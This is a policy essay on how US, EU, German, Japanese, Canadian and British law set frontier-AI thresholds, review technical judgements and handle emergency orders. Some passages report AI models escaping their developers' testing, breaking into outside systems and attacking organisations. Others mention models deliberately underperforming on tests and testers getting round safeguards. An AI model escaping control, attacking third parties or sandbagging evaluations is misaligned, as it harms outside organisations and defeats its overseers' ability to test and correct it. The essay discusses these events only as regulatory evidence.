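The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though they also created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois went a little further in 2026 with SB 315. It differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

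SB 53's definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. An agency could have lowered the threshold under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend that the legislature lower it.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. That pace is a good reason not to write particular safeguards into a statute. The same reasoning applies to a compute threshold that only the legislature can change, because it goes out of date too.

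The table compares the state laws with SB 1047 and with H.R. 9925, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Who sets the threshold for coverage? | Who can change it? | Who tests the model? | Who can stop a release? | What may a court review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Legislature | A state agency, for operations but not cost | Developer, with outside audits | A court, if the attorney general sues | Whether the developer took an unreasonable risk |
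| SB 53 (California) | Legislature | Legislature, with yearly advice | Developer | Nobody | Whether the developer reported honestly and kept to its framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Legislature | Legislature | Developer | Nobody | Much the same as in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Legislature | Legislature | Developer, with outside audits | Nobody | Whether the developer met its duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Congress | An under secretary, upwards only | Developer, and a private verifier for the largest | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Regulations and final emergency orders |

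*Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute about federal agencies, so it does not control how much state courts defer to state agencies. New York's oversight office might therefore receive more or less deference than a federal regulator would for the same reading of identical language.

### A threshold that can only go up

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so developers could not stay under the threshold by leaving those stages out of the count.

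The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a verifier. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending could therefore train an extremely capable model without anyone outside the company having to check its safeguards.

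As in California, developers would choose their own thresholds for dangerous capability. But the under secretary would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, and verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough.

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives also lets the under secretary "increase" the compute threshold by regulation. The under secretary must set it "at the level the Under Secretary determines is best calculated to" cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest.

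After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably treat those words as an express grant of discretion. It would accept any reasonable number, as long as the under secretary had considered the factors listed in the bill, such as better algorithms and cheaper hardware. But the under secretary could only raise the threshold, because the bill says "increase". An under secretary who lowered it to 10^25 to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models would lose in court, however good the evidence was.

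Oddly, the under secretary may only raise the threshold, but must take into account better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Raising it would also be hard to defend under *State Farm* while models below 10^26 were advancing the frontier. The sponsors may have worried about small companies, since falling costs will let more of them reach 10^26 each year. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Obernolte describing the bill as focused on the largest developers and most advanced models. But the revenue and spending tests already spare small companies the heavier duties, so the bill could let the threshold move both ways without burdening them much.

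The bill gives the under secretary no similar discretion over what "catastrophic risk" means, and the definition could easily lead to a lawsuit. One part covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". If a new model can write attack software that a free downloadable model can also write, the developer would argue that this help is already public. The under secretary could point to another clause, which excludes information only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model". That clause would make little sense if downloadable models counted as public sources. The under secretary has the better argument, but a court would decide, and it would owe the agency's view only Skidmore respect.

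### Replaying June under the July bill

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. A developer that broke an order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day.

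These rules would have improved the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce would have had to tell the company the basis for its order and what would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the restriction. If Commerce had rescinded the order on the eighteenth day, it would have had to publish its reasons, except for sensitive details.

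But the secretary could issue a provisional order without any test or other technical assessment of the models, and would only have to consult the under secretary, not follow the advice. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so no court could have examined the evidence during those 18 days. Forty-five days is a long time to keep a product off the market without a judge looking at the evidence. A better bill would require a CAISI test within the first week or two and allow a court to review the result.

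The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. Developers would not have the bill's new rights for models that used fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold. The secretary could not issue an emergency order against such a model even if it were dangerous, but officials could still use export controls, which courts can barely review.

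### The proposals of late 2026

The July bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Three newer proposals were competing for attention by then. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican had outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and then released a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous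 models, according to Hashim and colleagues, whose comparison this table is based on.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard? | Who tests the model? | Who can stop a release? | Could states be stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | No binding federal standard | Private verifiers | The government, if the model is dangerous | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through its evaluations | Private verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | Yes |
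| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Yes |

The MONITOR Act and the July version of FRONTIER differ partly in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, so an inconclusive test result, such as 27 hacking tasks solved out of 50, could be enough to keep a model off the market. Under FRONTIER, the developer could release the same model unless the secretary could justify an emergency order.

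The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Because the draft explicitly grants this power, a court would probably find the clear authorisation that the major questions doctrine requires. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the court would also look for guidance on what rate of growth is too fast. CAISI would then have to show that a developer had exceeded the limit, which would be hard with evidence like METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic had sped up by between 1.3 and 3 times.

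Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for time horizons to grow 32-fold at METR's recent estimate. The power to halt models in an emergency would begin almost at once, so for more than a year the secretary could halt a model but would have no routine tests to identify which models to halt.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a set of principles that favour federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Principles cannot show who would set a threshold or what a court could review. They may still matter a good deal, because Cantwell would be in line to lead the committee if Democrats control Congress from January, as Hashim and colleagues expect.

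### Three ways to write the threshold

Two imaginary models show how much the wording matters. An efficient one that used 8 × 10^25 operations can shut down a hospital network, while a wasteful one that used 2 × 10^26 operations is harmless and cannot break into anything.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute covers the harmless model but not the dangerous one. Developers can plan around such a number and would struggle to challenge it in court, but only the legislature can correct it.

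If an agency may revise the threshold, the result depends on whether the agency can raise it, lower it or both, and how quickly. The July bill would let the under secretary raise the threshold to exempt the harmless model, but not lower it to cover the dangerous one. SB 1047 would have let an agency move the threshold in either direction, though the dangerous model might still not have been covered if it had cost less than $100 million.

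The July bill also sets a slow timetable for changing the threshold, requiring a review only every two years and delaying any change for at least 180 days after the final regulation. If Congress allowed reductions but kept that timetable, and writing a regulation took six months, the threshold could be three years behind the technology. If the computation needed for a given skill fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall 27-fold in that time. With yearly reviews and a regulation that took effect within six months, the lag would be at most 18 months, and the drop about fivefold.

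Even perfect timing could not solve the main problem. The dangerous model used less compute than the harmless one, so any compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the harmless one.

A capability standard can divide the decisions between Congress and an agency. Congress might cover any model able to disable a hospital network without expert help, "as defined by regulations of the Secretary". The agency, rather than a court, would decide what "disable" and "expert help" meant and choose the tasks, tools, number of attempts and passing score. A developer could still argue that the agency had ignored evidence or run a bad test. The developer also might not know whether the law applied until it had finished an expensive training run.

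| Drafting choice | The dangerous model | The harmless model | What could a developer challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Missed | Covered | Very little beyond the count |
| Number the agency may only raise | Missed | Covered until the agency raises it | The reasons for the new number |
| Number the agency may move both ways | Covered if the agency lowers it in time | Covered too | The reasons for the new number |
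| Capability standard the agency defines | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered | The definition, the test and the finding |

The agency still has to know which models to test, so a capability standard works best with a low compute threshold. Developers of models above 10^25 could be required to test them and report the results, and the capability standard could determine which models face restrictions. The developer of the harmless model would then only have to test it and report the results. If the same threshold triggered full licensing, as it might under a bill like MONITOR, covering too many models would be much more expensive.

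King prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers to "baking detailed technical standards into law". He is right that the details should stay out of the statute, but verifiers would have an easier job if the statute named the danger they were trying to prevent.

### A new office with no budget

Critics doubt that the government could run the system proposed in the July bill. The bill creates the under secretary in its list of definitions and leaves the appointment to the commerce secretary, without a Senate vote. It provides no money except fees to cover the cost of registering developers. It also gives the new office no special power to pay the salaries that AI specialists command, or to subpoena a developer's records after an incident. Yet the office would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, each with public comment, when a single set can take an agency years.

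The sponsors seem to have wanted a small office. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the new office's rulemaking authority "narrow", and private verifiers would do most of the technical work. Congress also usually provides money in separate spending laws, and the under secretary could set up expert panels to advise on verifiers' licences. These are reasonable answers, but they don't explain the deadlines. An office that must hire its first staff and judge whether a verifier's tests are adequate would need money from the first day.

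Another objection is that the people who test a model, whether Illinois's auditors or the July bill's verifiers, lack the power to stop its release. Even if a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary would not have to act. Smaller developers would have no verifier to warn of such a risk. Supporters can answer that an elected president's appointee should make such a serious decision. Congress could keep that arrangement and still require the secretary to explain in writing, within a few days, why a verifier's warning did not justify an order.

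### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the ban to state laws on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks, but removed the time limit. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the ban was aimed at.

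The sponsors wanted one set of rules for the whole country, and Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower ban in a statement published by Capitol Releases. States could still have applied general laws such as negligence law, protected children and regulated how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could have sued developers for breaking the federal rules.

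The ban has three drafting problems. It applies to state laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, is not new. Trahan's summary suggests otherwise, but a court would rely mainly on the bill's text. The ban would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so for months neither state nor federal law might require them to have one. And if a court struck down the federal reporting duties on free-speech grounds, the ban on state reporting laws might survive, because courts usually try to save the rest of a statute.

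By December the politics had changed, and none of the three newer proposals would override stricter state laws. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to write its own safeguards.

A federal minimum would let states correct a weak national rule without waiting for Congress, and it would show which kinds of audits work. But developers would have to file several sets of reports and perhaps work with several definitions of the same danger. A company that offers one model across the country would probably build it to satisfy the strictest state. California's legislature could then set the safety standard for people in Texas, who can't vote in California elections.

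## How do Europe, Canada and Japan handle contested technical judgements?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers based in California. Since August 2026, officials in Brussels have been able to enforce its rules for these models with inspections and fines. Canada and Japan regulate frontier models much more lightly, but their courts, like Germany's, have long experience of reviewing experts' judgements on other subjects.

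### How a model enters the European class

The closest category in EU law to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer does not need a licence, so a mistaken classification adds work and expense for the developer but does not keep the model off the market.

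A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. This threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. Compute is a weak measure of capability, but the EU uses it mainly to assign the burden of proof.

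Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer planning to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice may therefore arrive before the model exists.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission said it expects these arguments to concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the evidence is insufficient, the Commission rejects the arguments and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and an inconclusive result, such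 as 27 hacking tasks solved out of 50, would probably not be enough to exempt the model.

The definition of high-impact capabilities depends on what the most advanced models can do at the time. A new model in 2028 that only matched the best of 2026 might fall outside the class, even if it was trained with far more than 10^25 operations. That keeps the class small, but hackers could do as much damage to a hospital with that model as they could have done with the best models of 2026.

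The Commission can also add a model to the class if it falls below the threshold. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* shows that these begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The others include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could use this power to add a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, whereas neither California's SB 53 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let an official bring such a model under its rules. But the Commission would have to show that the model belongs in the class, so an inconclusive test would favour the developer.

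### Sixty scientists with an alarm

The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two years, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the class. *Article 90* of the AI Act requires the alert to give reasons and describe the facts.

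An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A third of the members can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model or add it to the class, but it doesn't have to do any of these.

This arrangement separates expert judgement from the power to act more clearly than the American government did in June 2026. The experts can issue written alerts, and politically responsible officials decide how to respond. The panel's weakness is that its members have other jobs and depend on the Commission and the developers for evidence. They may struggle to gather 31 votes for an alert about a model that few of them have been able to examine.

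A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also keep a public list of the models in the class, though it can protect trade secrets.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an amendment within three months, or six if either extends the period. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the Act, although the Commission had evidence that algorithms had improved.

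The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge their answers, but developers are the first to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most value-laden of the five questions.

### The AI Office's first four months

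The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission says it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

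The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff for its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández separately counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But an implementing regulation in force since 10 August lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The same regulation governs how developers give access to their models, and how they can see the case file and reply to preliminary findings before any fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

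The first serious test concerned models that had escaped from their developers' testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

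The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall.

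OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel supplied some of the questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out, say whether it had affected the EU, and describe what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel can do this kind of work well because a scientist is more likely than a lawyer to know which log files to ask for.

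*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

That is slow compared with the American Commerce Department, which stopped two models within days of learning about a problem. But in the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic know which law applies, can answer the regulator's questions and will see the case file before any fine. The EU case was also less urgent, because the break-ins were already over when Brussels started asking about them. It is unknown how quickly the AI Office would act against a model that was still helping attackers.

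Critics think the office relies too heavily on the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The EU could probably check a few of these claims with 36 evaluators.

### Is an escaped test model on the market?

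The investigations may fail on a question of legal scope rather than safety. The AI Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the testing incidents therefore fall outside the Act, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

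Both readings have some merit. A company has to test a model to learn its risks, and rules that punished companies for every bad result would discourage testing. But a model that breaks into someone else's computers has done harm, whether or not it is for sale. The answer may also depend on whether customers already had access to the escaped models or closely related ones.

If the dispute reaches court, the judges will decide what the exclusion means. EU courts do not defer to the Commission on the meaning of a law, just as American courts have not deferred to agencies on this since *Loper Bright*. EU courts defer much more to the Commission on technical assessments.

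### Antibiotics in animal feed

EU judges set aside a technical assessment only if officials made a "manifest error", misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. In *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), an order about a medicine, the European Court of Justice added that judges may not replace the officials' assessment of complex facts with their own. Judges can check that the facts are accurate and that officials followed the procedure.

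The best-known application is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a judgment of the EU's Court of First Instance. Farmers were adding small amounts of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council banned four of these antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only maker of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

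The Council banned virginiamycin even though the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined it and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. That finding gave Pfizer a strong argument against the ban, but the court rejected all of its claims.

The judges held that officials may act before scientists have proved a danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first obtain a scientific assessment good enough for them to understand what they are deciding. They then decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political choice. Officials may reject their scientists' conclusion, because the scientists have no democratic mandate, but they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they reject. The Council passed this test by drawing on other expert reports and on evidence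 in the committee's own opinion.

This rule would be useful for frontier AI. Suppose the scientific panel found that a model was no better at cyberattack than models anyone can download for free, and the Commission put it in the systemic-risk class anyway. The Commission could do so out of caution, but it would have to explain, at a level the panel's members would take seriously, why the tests might have missed something.

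Manifest-error review can also be stricter than it sounds. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled as certain powders. An expert committee had relied on a rat study and calculated how badly the dust had overloaded the animals' lungs. The committee used the density of single particles, but the particles form clumps with air gaps between them, so the dust took up more space than the committee had assumed. The overload might therefore have explained the tumours. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

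An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it counted a model's ten attempts at one break-in as ten separate tasks. Judges could see that error without knowing how a neural network works. They are much less likely to be able to tell whether a model had deliberately underperformed, and under the EU test they would not usually try.

### A reactor on the Rhine

In the 1970s, German courts had to decide how much of nuclear safety a legislature could leave unspecified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions required by the "state of science and technology", but it did not say what those precautions were. Opponents of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar argued that this phrase was too vague a basis for such an important decision.

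In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the country's nuclear power law. It held that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, and that it had done so. But the court thought a detailed statute would protect people less well than an open one, because a detailed statute would fix safety standards as they stood when parliament passed it, while an open one would oblige officials to keep up with new knowledge.

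Under the German standard, the "state of science and technology", officials must refuse the licence if scientists think a precaution is necessary and nobody yet knows how to build it. German law also uses a weaker standard, the "state of technology", which requires only the best methods that engineers have shown to work. The court accepted that some risk would always remain. It held that citizens had to bear dangers remote enough to dismiss on grounds of practical reason, and that parliament had to reconsider its decision if new evidence undermined it.

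The Kalkar ruling left open who should judge the science in a particular case. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg had stopped a nuclear plant at Wyhl because it thought the reactor vessel needed extra protection against bursting. A higher court disagreed, and in 1985 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the plant's licence. It ruled that assessing risk was the executive's job and that judges should not replace its assessment with their own.

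Judges could still ask whether officials had collected enough data and made sufficiently cautious assumptions. Officials also had to consider every scientifically defensible view, including minority views. In AI, a few researchers may suspect a hidden capability that most testers think unlikely. Under this rule, officials could decide against the minority but would have to show that they had considered its evidence.

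German courts sometimes rule against the executive. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had already been idle for ten years, was unlawful because officials had not assessed the earthquake risk properly. In 2013 a court in Schleswig annulled the licence for a nuclear waste store at Brunsbüttel because officials had not shown that they had adequately examined the risks of terrorist attacks and the crash of a very large airliner. They had kept part of their analysis secret, which made it harder to defend. An agency that bases its decisions on a classified AI test could have the same difficulty in a German court.

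Neither the Wyhl reactor nor the Kalkar reactor ever produced electricity. Protesters and politicians stopped Wyhl, and the finished plant at Kalkar is now an amusement park. The courts had decided who could judge the risk without persuading the public to accept it.

### What the residents of Ikata could not know

Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a similar case in 1992. Residents near the Ikata nuclear plant had sued in 1973 to cancel its permit. The prime minister had granted the permit after a committee of experts reviewed the reactor's design.

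The court asked whether the government's decision, based on the expert review, was unreasonable, rather than whether the reactor was safe. The judges first considered whether the safety criteria were unreasonable by current scientific standards, then looked for errors or omissions in the review that were too serious to overlook. They found neither problem and upheld the permit.

The ruling's use of the word "current" would suit frontier AI well. Japanese courts generally take it to mean the science at the time of the court's judgment, not when the permit was granted. American courts usually judge an agency's decision on what the agency could have known at the time. Under the Japanese approach, a court that learned of a better test of a model's hacking ability a year after a licensing decision could take it into account.

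Residents who challenge a permit normally have to prove that it is unlawful, but the government and the power company hold almost all the safety documents. The court therefore required the government to show first that its criteria and its review were reasonable. If the government failed to do so, judges could presume that they were unreasonable. A hospital that challenged the release of an AI model would have the same problem, since it would have no access to the model, the test logs or the developer's staff.

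For many years, the Ikata test did little for residents. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, they won only two cases against nuclear plants, and higher courts reversed both. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. Judges who ask whether an expert review was reasonable rely on the experts' independence, and in Japan the experts were often too close to the power companies.

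Some courts have since applied the test more strictly. In December 2020 a district court in Osaka cancelled the permission for two reactors at Ohi. The regulator had estimated the largest likely earthquake from a formula based on the average of past earthquakes. The court found that the regulator had not considered how far individual earthquakes could depart from that average, although its own guide required this. The government appealed. An AI agency would make much the same mistake if it ignored the margin of error in a score of 64 out of 100.

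### A spy's son in Toronto

Canadian judges usually accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it is reasonable, even if they would have preferred another. American judges have had to choose the best reading themselves since *Loper Bright*.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided the leading case, *Canada v. Vavilov*, in December 2019. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Anyone born in Canada is normally a citizen, but the Citizenship Act makes an exception for children of a diplomat or other "representative or employee" of a foreign government. An official cancelled Vavilov's citizenship after deciding that the exception covered spies.

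The court started by presuming that when a legislature gives a decision to an agency, it wants the agency to make that decision, including any legal interpretation it requires. But the court examined the official's reasons closely. She had relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "employee" and had not addressed the evidence that parliament had meant only people with diplomatic privileges. The court found her interpretation unreasonable, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

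The case shows that reasonableness review can be demanding. Under *Chevron*, an agency could win by showing that its reading of the statute was permissible, but *Vavilov* also requires the agency's written reasons to be coherent, fit the facts and answer the main arguments against them.

In the dispute over the 60-point hacking benchmark, an American court might strike down the rule because it preferred the developer's reading of "increase". A Canadian court would first ask how the agency had answered the developer's objection that a free model is already almost as dangerous. The rule would probably survive if the agency had given a coherent answer, but not if it had ignored the objection. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2024 that this kind of review normally applies to regulations.

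Canadian judges do decide some legal questions for themselves, including constitutional questions, questions of central importance to the whole legal system, and disputes over which of two agencies has power. They also do so when a statute gives people a right to appeal to a court. A Canadian AI law could therefore give courts the last word on what "dangerous" means by adding a right of appeal, just as an American law can give it to an agency by adding "as determined by the Secretary".

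Defenders of *Loper Bright* can fairly reply that if courts accept any reasonable reading of a statute, an agency can change its reading after an election, and developers would rather know what the law means. *Vavilov* limits such changes by requiring an agency to justify a departure from its past practice, but it does not give developers the fixed reading that an American court would.

### Testing without power in Britain

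Britain has put most of its effort into gathering evidence. It set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, inside the government department for science and technology. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, and studies how to get past their safeguards. Like CAISI, it has no power over developers.

But it is much better funded than CAISI, has more than 100 technical staff, and has published results that help with the hardest questions. In a December 2025 report, it said its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had examined. For one kind of biological misuse, experts needed about ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get round those of another model released six months later. These results give whoever has to judge the safeguards some evidence, though they don't show whether either set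 was adequate.

The institute's lack of power probably helps it get access, but it also lets a developer refuse, or hand over a model too late for proper tests. The institute's independence can also be questioned, because it belongs to a government that has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

The institute makes no binding decisions, so courts have almost nothing to review. Mistakes in its tests can come to light only if it publishes enough detail for other researchers to find them.

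### What could an American AI law borrow?

Courts in Europe, Canada and Japan would ask different questions about an agency that refused to license a model because the model solved 64 of 100 hacking tasks.

| Legal system | What would judges ask about the refusal? | A case that officials lost |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Were the facts accurate, and did officials avoid any obvious error? | Titanium dioxide (2022) |
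| Germany | Did officials collect enough data and make cautious assumptions? | Mülheim-Kärlich (1998) |
| Japan | Is the benchmark reasonable by today's science, and did the review have a serious gap? | Ohi (2020, appealed) |
| Canada | Do the reasons hold together and answer the developer's main objections? | *Vavilov* (2019) |

Congress could copy several of these rules. It could presume that a model above a low compute threshold is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise, as in the EU. It could require officials who overrule their own testers to give reasons of the same scientific standard as the testers' findings, as in *Pfizer*. That would have forced the Commerce Department to consult some testers in June 2026 or admit that it had not. Congress could also adopt the Japanese rule that the agency must first show that its review was sound, or tell courts to consider tests published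 after the decision. American judges could not easily add such procedures, because *Vermont Yankee* limits their power to impose procedures that Congress has not required.

The German standard would be much harder to apply to AI. Reactor engineers knew a lot about steel, pressure and heat even when a design was new, and they could add a safety margin by making a wall thicker. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate a margin. If officials had to refuse a licence whenever science could not yet show how to prevent a serious harm, they might have to refuse every frontier model, because nobody can fully inspect one. They could avoid this by calling the remaining doubts a risk that citizens must bear, but the court in the Kalkar case gave that choice to parliament.

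Deference to officials also depends on who the officials are. German ministries had permanent staff and standing committees of reactor experts, who mostly kept their jobs when governments changed. An American agency may get a new head and new priorities after an election, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress can do little to prevent this. Japan's regulators were also stable, but the industry still captured them. The EU's AI Office is new, so its staff have had little time to gain experience or be captured by industry.

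Some rules depend on constitutions. The European Parliament can block a new compute threshold on its own, but under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, the US Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. To adopt Canada's approach to legal interpretation, Congress would have to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, and some justices might hold even that unconstitutional.

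Legal systems also differ in who they allow to bring a case. Germans who lived near a planned reactor could challenge its licence in court, partly because their constitution obliges the state to protect life. In the EU, a developer can sue if the Commission puts its model in the systemic-risk class. A hospital that thought the Commission had wrongly left a model out could use the AI Office's complaint tool, but it usually could not sue, because EU law would let it challenge only decisions that concern it directly and individually. European judges may therefore see many more claims that the Commission was too strict than that it was too lax.

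These courts were slow. Pfizer waited almost four years for a judgment, the titanium dioxide dispute lasted just over five, and the residents of Ikata waited nineteen. The Ikata reactor was still running when the residents lost, so the judgment still mattered to them. A developer would probably have withdrawn a disputed AI model long before a court ruled on it, so the judgment would mainly help officials assess the model's successors.
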